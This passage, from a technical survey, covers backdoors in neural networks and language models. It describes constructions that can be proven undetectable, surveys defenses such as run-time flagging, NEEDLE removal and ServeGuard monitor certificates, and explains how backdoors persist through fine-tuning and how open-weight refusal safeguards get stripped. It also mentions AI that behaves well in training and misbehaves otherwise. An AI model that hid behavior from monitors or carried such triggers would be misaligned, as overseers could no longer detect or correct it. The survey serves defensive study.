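The second kind is a random one-layer ReLU network, which compares the average output of its hidden units with a threshold. The backdoor makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis. Its assumed difficulty depends on the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has hidden a small group of mutually connected points in a random network of connections. This backdoor can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*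 (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adds that the guarantee of undetectability is weaker than usual in cryptography, because a test's advantage in detecting the backdoor shrinks toward zero but isn't negligible.

These results are much narrower than the signature result. Modern networks train their hidden layers, so their weights don't follow a known random distribution. Both white-box backdoors are also easy to copy, since subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals the secret direction.

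A backdoor can be provably hidden without giving its owner an advantage, and the lattice-based backdoor is an example. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

### What this means for certifying robustness

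A classifier is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and someone has an undetectable backdoor for that method. For every input, some small change then flips the backdoored classifier's answer, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust one.

An efficient certifier that approves 90% of the honest classifiers must therefore wrongly approve about 90% of the backdoored ones. One that never approves a backdoored classifier must also reject nearly all the honest ones. The verification tools used in provable repair never certify a false property, so on classifiers like these they would almost always have to stop without an answer or run for an impractically long time.

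Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a serious obstacle for any robust training method, including future ones. The signature backdoor works with every training method, but it fools only certifiers that query the classifier without reading its weights. A certifier that reads the weights could refuse any network containing a signature check.

The white-box backdoors would also defeat that certifier, but the lattice-based one is a weak example. If an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples in the backdoored networks, the same method must also work on the honest ones, because otherwise someone could use it to tell the two apart. The honest networks therefore weren't robust to changes of that size either.

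### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can, if honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. An honest company might do this to protect its methods or to keep people from recovering private training data from the weights.

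The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee isn't enough by itself, because a backdoored network and a clean one give different outputs on the triggering inputs, so Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that one-way functions exist. Under both assumptions, they prove that any training method followed by obfuscation admits a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

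This removes the restriction to random hidden layers, but it assumes a much less natural version of honest training. Every network, clean or backdoored, contains strange circuitry, so an inspector can't treat that circuitry as evidence of a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues call these constructions inefficient and far from practical. The theorem does not cover a buyer who receives an ordinary, unobfuscated network.

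Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no insignificant digits where a signature could be hidden, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides information in the wording of an ordinary-looking text. Their construction is theoretical, and they did not build a working model.

### Differences too small for any test

The proofs so far leave open that an inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical result, which limits every test, however long it takes. It applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random, normally distributed weights that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they can stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors. The inputs must be whole numbers within some range.

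Their backdoor also differs in its effect, because it makes two clearly different inputs produce nearly the same output, which they call a collision. The trainer knows a secret vector z, made of 1s and −1s, that the first layer maps to nearly zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the output.

For example, with a single row of weights (0.9, −0.5, 0.4) and z = (1, 1, −1), the input (3, 5, 2) gives 2.7 − 2.5 + 0.8 = 1. Adding z changes the input to (4, 6, 1), which gives 3.6 − 3 + 0.4 = 1 as well. Anyone can find z for three inputs by trying all eight sign patterns, but for 784 inputs there are 2⁷⁸⁴ patterns. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about lattices, that no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output that are nearly as close together as those z provides.

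Only this last claim depends on the lattice assumption. The argument that the backdoor is hard to detect uses only probability. The secret leaves a trace, because each row of weights has almost no component along z, so it is slightly shorter than a random row. The sum of all the squared weights averages about mn − m instead of mn, but it also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about √(2mn).

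If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the averages differ by 100 while the standard deviation is about 1,414, so adding up the squared weights is only slightly better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can beat this one by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. The advantage is proportional to √(m/n), which shrinks slowly as the compression n/m increases, so it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

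They measure the strength of a backdoor by comparing the closest collision an outsider can efficiently find with those the trainer can make. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. In the example, this is about 10²⁷/β. β can be large in a deep network. With the usual setting of leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them, each layer can multiply β by 100.

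Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier used these lists to identify the items with about 89% accuracy. With the backdoor, a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version produced much more similar lists than two different boots did. However, this network compresses n = 784 inputs into m = 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little about this demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and leave precise calculations for particular networks to future work.

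In a separate experiment on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted secret gave outputs hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best vectors found by three search methods. But the experiment used a stronger backdoor than the theorem allows. A test with enough time could detect a backdoor of that strength, and it is not known whether an efficient test could.

The condition on later layers excludes most ordinary classifiers, because reducing many numbers to a few class scores makes some different inputs indistinguishable. Within these limits, a developer could also use the construction legitimately, to prove who trained a network. The developer would reveal z, and anyone could check it by running the network on two inputs. z would then no longer be secret, so repeated proofs would need a cryptographic method that shows the developer knows z without disclosing it.

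### Image classifiers in ordinary use

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, base a proof of undetectability for pretrained classifiers on sparse PCA. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, rather than with the original itself. Nobody would normally release such a copy, and the comparison makes the inspector's task harder than it would be with an ordinary pretrained network. They also note that the proof relies on ReLU, while many newer networks use other activation functions.

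Eggen and colleagues started with unmodified versions of two common classifiers, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. They changed one layer in each so that adding a faint pattern to images of one class makes the network assign them to another. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change when the inspector has no clean model for comparison. In 16 tests, four of which are in the table, the pattern worked on 85% to 100% of images.

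| Network and change of class | Pattern works on clean network | Pattern works on backdoored network | Overall accuracy, clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, one blood cell type to another | 0% | 89% | 99%, 99% |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94%, 91% |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95%, 94% |
| ResNet18, tissue slide background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93%, 84% |

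The first row is a clear demonstration. In the third row, the pattern worked almost as well on the clean network, so the backdoor added little to an ordinary adversarial example. The last row conflicts with the formal definition of undetectability, because anyone who knows how accurate a clean network should be can easily measure a drop of nine percentage points. Eggen and colleagues assume that the buyer can't train a clean network, but a buyer might still know the usual accuracy from published results.

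The papers prove different things, and each depends on its own idea of an honest network.

| Work | Honest network | What the work establishes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box undetectable, non-replicable | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One random hidden layer | White-box undetectable, replicable | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
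| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, then obfuscated | White-box undetectable, non-replicable | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained classifier with added noise | White-box undetectable | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers | Every test has only a small advantage | None for hiding it; lattice problems are hard for keeping others from using it |
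| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary trained classifier | Works in experiments | Undetectability is a conjecture |

Other researchers have built working backdoors by writing weights directly, but have not proved them white-box undetectable. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin altered trained image classifiers by hand, and their backdoors evaded existing defenses. Draguns and colleagues put a cryptographic check into transformer language models, so that even someone who can read all the weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the hidden behavior.

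## What a defender can do about backdoors written into weights

A defender's options depend partly on how a backdoor got into the network. An attacker who poisons the training data relies on gradient descent to teach the network which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from examples. An attacker who writes the weights directly can install such a rule, because the network doesn't need to learn it.

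### What poisoning can't hide

A trigger can be a single fixed word, which a defender can block after finding it. It can also be a property that many inputs share, such as a style of writing. The attacker can then write a new input with that property whenever the defender blocks an old one, so the defender needs to identify the property.

Suppose an attacker poisons a model with 3,000 examples, each labeled as a trigger or not, and the model learns to react correctly to new triggers. A defender with 3,000 examples of the same kind can use the same training procedure to produce a model that recognizes triggers about as reliably as the backdoored model does.

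If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would be an algorithm that does so. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the model's prompt, the defender can read it. Otherwise the key can reach the weights only through the training labels, so training would still have to learn the rule from examples.

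Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret multiplier, adds the results and divides by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy version, one multiplier is 1 and the rest are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers are random. The attacker and the defender trained the same base model on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

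| Rule | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 secret multipliers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing gives 50%, so neither side learned the hard rule. The attacker's models only memorized their training examples. With just 16 multipliers, the rule is too small to be cryptographically secure, so this result shows only that gradient descent fails on it. In three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the two sides were also about equally accurate. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

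The theorem assumes that the defender has labeled examples drawn in the same way as the attacker's, which access to the weights doesn't provide. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text, and the defender used Piccolo, a search tool, to look for inputs that set off the backdoor. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples when they came from Piccolo as when they had perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

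The theorem does not cover direct construction, because no model has to learn the rule. The hard rule consists of 16 multiplications, a sum and a remainder. Someone who knows the multipliers could write that calculation into a network, much as Sah wrote a multiplication circuit, although none of the four models could learn it. A defender might still find the multipliers by reading the weights, so the attacker would also have to hide them. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers used in training, or who optimize the poisoned inputs instead of only labeling them. Every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted by some method other than labeling.

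### Flagging suspicious inputs at run time

The undetectability theorems concern a defender who examines a network before using it. At run time, the defender also has the input that may contain the trigger. This makes the plain signature backdoor easy to stop. A bank that finds the signature check in the weights can't forge a signature, but it can run the check on every loan application and reject any that contain a valid signature.

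Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the harder case, in which the defender doesn't know what to look for. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f with yes-or-no answers and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
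4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defense would be impossible in general, because the attacker could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input, and the defender couldn't tell which one was backdoored.

To check an input, the defender records the function's outputs on a sample of random inputs, learns from them, and predicts what the function should output on the input being checked. If the backdoor affects none of the sampled inputs, the prediction is effectively about f, the function without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

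A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an affected input. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) inputs, so at least 80% of samples contain no affected input. The prediction error also depends on the VC dimension d of the class of possible functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every combination of answers. Rules of the form "x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts 3 and rejects 5. If d is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the defender samples 2,000 inputs and, with enough votes, is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

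In general, the best possible defense fails with a probability proportional to dε, where d is the network's VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. Reliable defense therefore requires ε to be much smaller than 1/d. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly as large as its number of weights, or larger, so a backdoor in a network with a billion weights can be reliably defended against only if it affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor whose trigger has to match a 128-bit secret easily meets this condition.

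This result ignores computing time, and the prediction method behind it takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, the same defense becomes efficient. Christiano and colleagues show that defense can also be easier than learning, by constructing an artificial class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently although no efficient algorithm can learn it.

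Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random input reaches a given answer k questions deep with probability 1/2ᵏ. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must follow a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Random inputs rarely follow long paths in a tree of limited size, so the defender can flag any input that does. This takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas learning the tree would take many examples. The proof assumes all inputs are equally likely.

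If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense can detect backdoors in every network. An attacker can take a function whose answers look random, flip its answer on one input, the trigger, and obfuscate the result. Even when given the trigger, no efficient defender can then tell whether the function was changed noticeably better than by guessing.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly because they resemble an AI system that cooperates when it appears to be in training and misbehaves otherwise. Such a system's trigger wouldn't be random, and learning a new model from its answers might reproduce the problem. They therefore see more promise in defenses that examine how a network reaches its answer, like measuring the path through a tree. These defenses can also fail. In one of their examples, a logical formula has a backdoor that affects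 a single input, but each possible combination of values occurs at every gate on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove any backdoor a model might contain without looking for it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

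The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number such as 57 and has the program compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 50. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

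The same approach works when the quantity being predicted depends linearly on the model's inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, gets the model's predictions at those points, and extends the line to x. Suppose the true function is 2x + 1 and a backdoor makes the model answer 100 at x = 5. The model's answers at 3 and 4 are 7 and 9, and extending the line gives the correct value, 11. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median result. Each point individually has the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so a model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs is very likely to be accurate at the chosen points.

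The method magnifies small errors. If the answers at 3 and 4 are 7.1 and 8.9, the prediction at 5 is 10.7, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.3. With n inputs, the error can grow about n-fold. The basic theorem requires the model's usual error to be at most 1/(20n) of the error the user can accept, which is 1/20,000 for a model with 1,000 inputs. If the noise in the true values isn't malicious, a refined version reduces the growth to about n⁰·⁹. The growth is much worse for polynomials.

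Another version rebuilds the whole model. It works for shallow decision trees, functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, and some other functions. It queries the suspect model to find which basic patterns matter, then uses trustworthy labeled data to estimate how much each pattern contributes. As long as the suspect model was accurate overall, the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the rebuilt model.

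These methods don't use the weights, so obfuscating the weights doesn't defeat them. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a modest sample instead of assuming it, but does have to assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern. Nobody has shown that loan decisions, photographs or conversations do, and a defender who knows that a quantity is linear could often train a new model easily. The linear method's advantage is that it needs no labeled examples and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with n.

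### Adding noise and verifying the training

A simpler defense adds random noise to each input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and combines the answers. On a loan application, small random changes to the requested amount would destroy a signature in its last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed this defense in the 2022 paper that introduced the signature backdoor. The defense requires a limit on how much the attacker changes the input, because the noise has to be slightly larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can make larger changes, or concentrate them in fewer places. The noise needed to stop those changes might also ruin the classifier's answers to honest applications.

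Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the attacker can also corrupt the classifier's answers for every input near a chosen one. The classifier then gives the attacker's answer for all the noisy copies. This is why the linear method queries the classifier at points that are usually far from the suspicious input. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of one of the 2022 backdoors but doesn't test whether noise stops it.

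The bank could instead ask the firm to prove that it trained the classifier as agreed. Cryptographic methods let the firm run a long computation and produce a proof that the bank can check quickly. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoors tamper only with those. The bank could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

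Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also helps only if the bank knows which training method it wants and the firm just provides the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what to do when the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise. The bank must trust the training data too, because honest training on poisoned data still produces a backdoor.

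### Auditing a network from its weights

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models could find hidden problems in a network by reading its weights, without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with two small language models of 190 million weights each, one of which had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra received the weights as plain text and had to say which model had the backdoor. It could read and write files but couldn't run code.

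They also tested adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior. Two harmless adapters made a model talk as if it were explaining things to a child or act like a gloomy assistant. Two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. In a separate test, one adapter in each pair had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help.

| What the auditor had to pick out | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
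|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterward | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Malicious adapter without a trigger | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 (two reasoning settings) | At chance |

(The first two Qwen counts leave out runs that hit a length limit.)

A random guesser would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence that Astra can do the task. A random guesser would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but the 32 cases reuse the same four adapters, so they are not 32 independent tests.

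Even when Astra chose correctly, it never identified a trigger in any of these tests, and it never described what a malicious adapter did. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that a few rarely used tokens had trained values, whereas their values had barely changed in the clean model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but their values had probably changed because the gibberish used the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterward, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the attack made the model stop writing early.

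Astra has similar limits with game-playing networks. When Goworek and colleagues showed it the weights of the four game-playing networks from the MIT experiments, three times each, it named the game correctly every time. After they shuffled the weights, it did no better than chance. But much of the necessary information is in the first layer, and a simple heatmap of that layer shows where objects appear on the board. For a new network that plays Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, which is the kind of mistake about what an action does that an audit has to catch.

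Astra translated its own Breakout network into exact code, but that network was sparse and followed an explicit plan. An attacker has no reason to make a backdoor that easy to read. The backdoors in these audits all came from training, so the results don't show how well Astra would find one written directly into the weights. Programming tools would probably help by letting it compare weights systematically.

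### Cutting out a known backdoor

A defender who has discovered the trigger can try to edit the backdoor out. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, do this with NEEDLE, a method that resembles Astra's loop repair. NEEDLE compares the average residual stream during triggered responses with the average during ordinary ones, then makes a small adjustment to get a unit vector b that represents the backdoor. It then edits the attention and MLP matrices in the middle and later layers so that they no longer write along b.

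Simply removing b from the weights makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse them. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions and define u as the part of b that is perpendicular to all four. They change each column w of a matrix as follows:

w → w − (b·w / ‖u‖²) u

Since b·u equals ‖u‖², the new column has no component along b. Its components along the refusal directions stay the same because u is perpendicular to them.

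For example, in two dimensions, let b be (0.8, 0.6) and let the only refusal direction be (0, 1). Then u is (0.8, 0). The column (2, 1) becomes (−0.75, 1), which is perpendicular to b and keeps its refusal component of 1. Removing b alone would give (0.24, −0.32), which reverses the column's effect on refusals. Editing one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects the drift in refusals as it goes.

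Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two models. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code.

| Share of triggered prompts that set off the backdoor | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | 29.4% | 29.6% |
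| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered the models' general abilities by less than 1% on average. The rate of harmful responses rose by 4.0 percentage points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 in Qwen. NEEDLE worked perfectly on the code backdoors and least well on those that cause refusals, where up to 15.5% of triggered prompts still set off the backdoor. Removing these backdoors means removing the refusals they cause while preserving the model's normal refusals, which are nearly the same behavior.

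All the backdoors in these tests came from poisoned training data. NEEDLE also requires the defender to be able to add the trigger to any prompt. A defender can't do this with a signature backdoor, because each new trigger needs a new signature, and would have only the triggered inputs that someone had already caught. An attacker who writes the weights could also try to spread the behavior over many directions, so that no single b captures it.

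### Certificates for released weights

The undetectability theorems show that a user can't always distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, but a publisher can still prove that its weights have a particular structure. In *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026), the publisher of an adapter builds it so that one kind of hidden behavior is impossible and then supplies a proof.

Suppose a safety monitor checks a language model by computing Mx, where x is the residual stream vector and M is a fixed, public matrix. If Mδ = 0, adding δ to x doesn't change Mx. An adapter that adds BAx to an attention layer's calculation, where A and B are small matrices, might still respond to δ and so carry a signal hidden from the monitor.

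It doesn't help to look for adapters that respond to directions a monitor misses, because honestly trained adapters respond to them too. A monitor of one attention head in GPT-2 misses 640 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Dahlem and Vieira found that an honestly trained adapter had 88% of its strength in those 640 dimensions and a random adapter had 91%.

ServeGuard instead requires A to equal CM for some matrix C. If the monitor doesn't detect a change δ, then Mδ = 0, so BAδ = BCMδ = 0 and the adapter can't respond to that change either. For instance, if the monitor reads only the first two of three numbers, the third column of A must be zero.

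The publisher proves that A = CM without revealing A or C. To save time, the proof shows only that (A − CM)r = 0 for ten random vectors r, which the publisher learns after committing to A and C. If A differs from CM, the chance that (A − CM)r is still zero is at most about 2⁻¹³ for each vector and 2⁻¹³⁰ for all ten. Producing the proofs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 took 555 seconds, and checking them took 4.1 seconds.

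On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, adapters restricted to reading a quarter of the dimensions kept 98% to 99% of the improvement that unrestricted adapters gave.

The certificate covers only the part of attention that determines what information a head copies between tokens, so it doesn't cover changes to the MLP layers. The base model has to be public, and the certificate doesn't remove that model's own responses to directions invisible to the monitor. The user also has to check that the weights they load are the certified ones, and ServeGuard includes a separate test for this. Most importantly, an adapter can pass and still contain a backdoor that uses directions visible to the monitor. The certificate ensures that information about such a backdoor reaches the monitor, but the monitor still has to recognize it.

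## Whether written-in behavior survives later changes to the weights

Companies often train a network further on their own data after they receive it, which changes the weights. This training might accidentally destroy a backdoor that a bank can't find in its loan classifier. It could also damage wanted behavior that somebody wrote into a network, such as Sah's calculator.

How much written-in behavior survives depends on who changes the weights and how. Further training uses gradients, so it mainly changes weights that affect the error on the training examples. Someone who can read the weights can find and delete a particular part.

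### Why training leaves a silent unit alone

The thirty-input backdoor unit described earlier adds v·ReLU(z) to the network's calculation, where z is its weighted sum plus its bias and v is its outgoing weight. If even one input bit differs from the trigger, z is at most −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. A slightly different input weight or bias would still leave z negative. A different v wouldn't matter either, because v multiplies 0. The derivatives of v·ReLU(z) are therefore:

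- for the weight on input xᵢ: v·xᵢ if z is positive, and 0 if z is negative
- for the bias: v if z is positive, and 0 if z is negative
- for v: ReLU(z), which is 0 if z is negative

While the unit is off, every derivative is 0. All 32 of its weights therefore keep their exact values through any number of training steps, as long as no training example contains the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive for the same reason. The signature check may have several layers, but it influences the classifier only through a final unit. That unit stays off unless the input contains a valid signature, and the bank's training data won't contain one. If the unit is a ReLU or a threshold, every derivative inside the check is 0 on that data.

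Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. The shrinkage is usually too small to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by about 0.1%.

Changes elsewhere in the network are a more serious threat. A check that reads a trained model's internal vectors can fail when training alters the layers that produce those vectors, though a check that reads the raw input is safe from such changes. Fine-tuning all the weights could also start to mix Sah's calculator with the language model, because only zeros separate the two and a weight of 0 can have a nonzero gradient.

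### A network that no gradient can change

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that anyone can turn a network N into a network N′ that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. They call N′ persistent because gradient steps never change it. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by only a constant factor, and building it takes time proportional to the size of N.

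N′ consists of three copies of N, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and a final unit that adds the three outputs and returns 1 if the total is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy, by any amount, can change only that copy's output, and the other two still form a majority. Unchanged copies always agree, so their total is 0 or 3, and the final unit's threshold can move anywhere between those values without changing the answer. Any one of the unit's three input weights can also change from 1 to anything above −1/2 without changing the answer. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, so here it is zero everywhere.

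The proof is for networks of threshold units, whose outputs jump between 0 and 1. A majority vote wouldn't protect a network with continuous outputs in the same way. The proof also requires that the loss depend on the weights only through the network's output, which rules out weight decay. Because N′ resists all training, an owner who tried to adapt it would notice that the error never falls. The signature backdoor is harder to notice, since the rest of the classifier trains normally.

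No one knows whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and persistent. The backdoor in random Fourier features uses cosine units, which have a nonzero slope almost everywhere, so training the hidden layer would change the weights that carry the secret.

### Edits to weights the model already uses

Facts written by model editing don't have this protection, because the edited matrix helps to process every token. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes what happens to edited facts after fine-tuning on unrelated data. In the worst case, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate of 1,000 edits from 93.23% to 50.45%. AlphaEdit had made these edits to Llama 2, using facts from a question-answering collection called zsRE.

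Fine-tuning all the weights removed a markedly larger share of edits than LoRA did, and AlphaEdit's edits were easier to remove than MEMIT's. But after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised the edits' success rate by 3.37 percentage points, so some edits that had failed began to work.

Hand-written game networks were even more fragile in Lehmann's training tests, because their units are active throughout the game. So writing a weight by hand doesn't make it durable, and the signature check lasts only because ordinary training never activates it.

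### What an editor can delete

None of these protections works against someone who edits the weights directly. Setting v to 0 removes the thirty-input unit. An owner who notices that N′ contains three identical copies can keep one, delete the others, and train the network normally again.

Written parts are often easy to find because, like Astra's Breakout network and Sah's calculator, they tend to be sparse, have unusually large weights or be separate from the rest of the network. An owner can also look for units that never activate on ordinary data and delete them without changing any answer on those data. An attacker could prevent this by giving a written unit a second, harmless function that activates it on ordinary data, but training would then start to change its weights.

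Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can carry out certain signature checks and that its weights would look more like trained ones, but they don't prove that nobody could tell the difference. They also suggest that obfuscating the network might make the backdoor harder to remove without ruining the classifier.

### Safeguards in models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor how people use the copies or recall them, so any safeguard has to be in the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that such models have few defenses and can be compromised in many ways. In many open models, refusal of harmful requests depends on a few directions in the residual stream, and a weight edit can remove this refusal behavior.

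The silent-unit argument gives little reason to expect safeguards to survive retraining. A backdoor stays off during retraining because the model's owner doesn't have the trigger, but anyone who wants to remove a safeguard against harmful requests can activate it by training on such requests. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make safeguards last.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an early method called TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, a simulated opponent fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, and TAR then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, TAR minimizes

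λ₁ · (average of L(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · R(θ),

where L is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, R is low when the model behaves normally on ordinary text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

The choice of L was crucial. When TAR maximized the opponent's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about the next word eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

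Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them lasting 500 steps. They scored the model on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful for weapons, where guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering (average) | Accuracy on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
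| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, while a score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3. In these tests, TAR was also less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that weren't used in its training.

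### Later tests of refusals

Other researchers found TAR weaker than its first results suggested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparisons partly because two later evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's text less fluent.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, a model that no longer refuses anything could be counted as dangerous even if it had lost the ability to give useful help.

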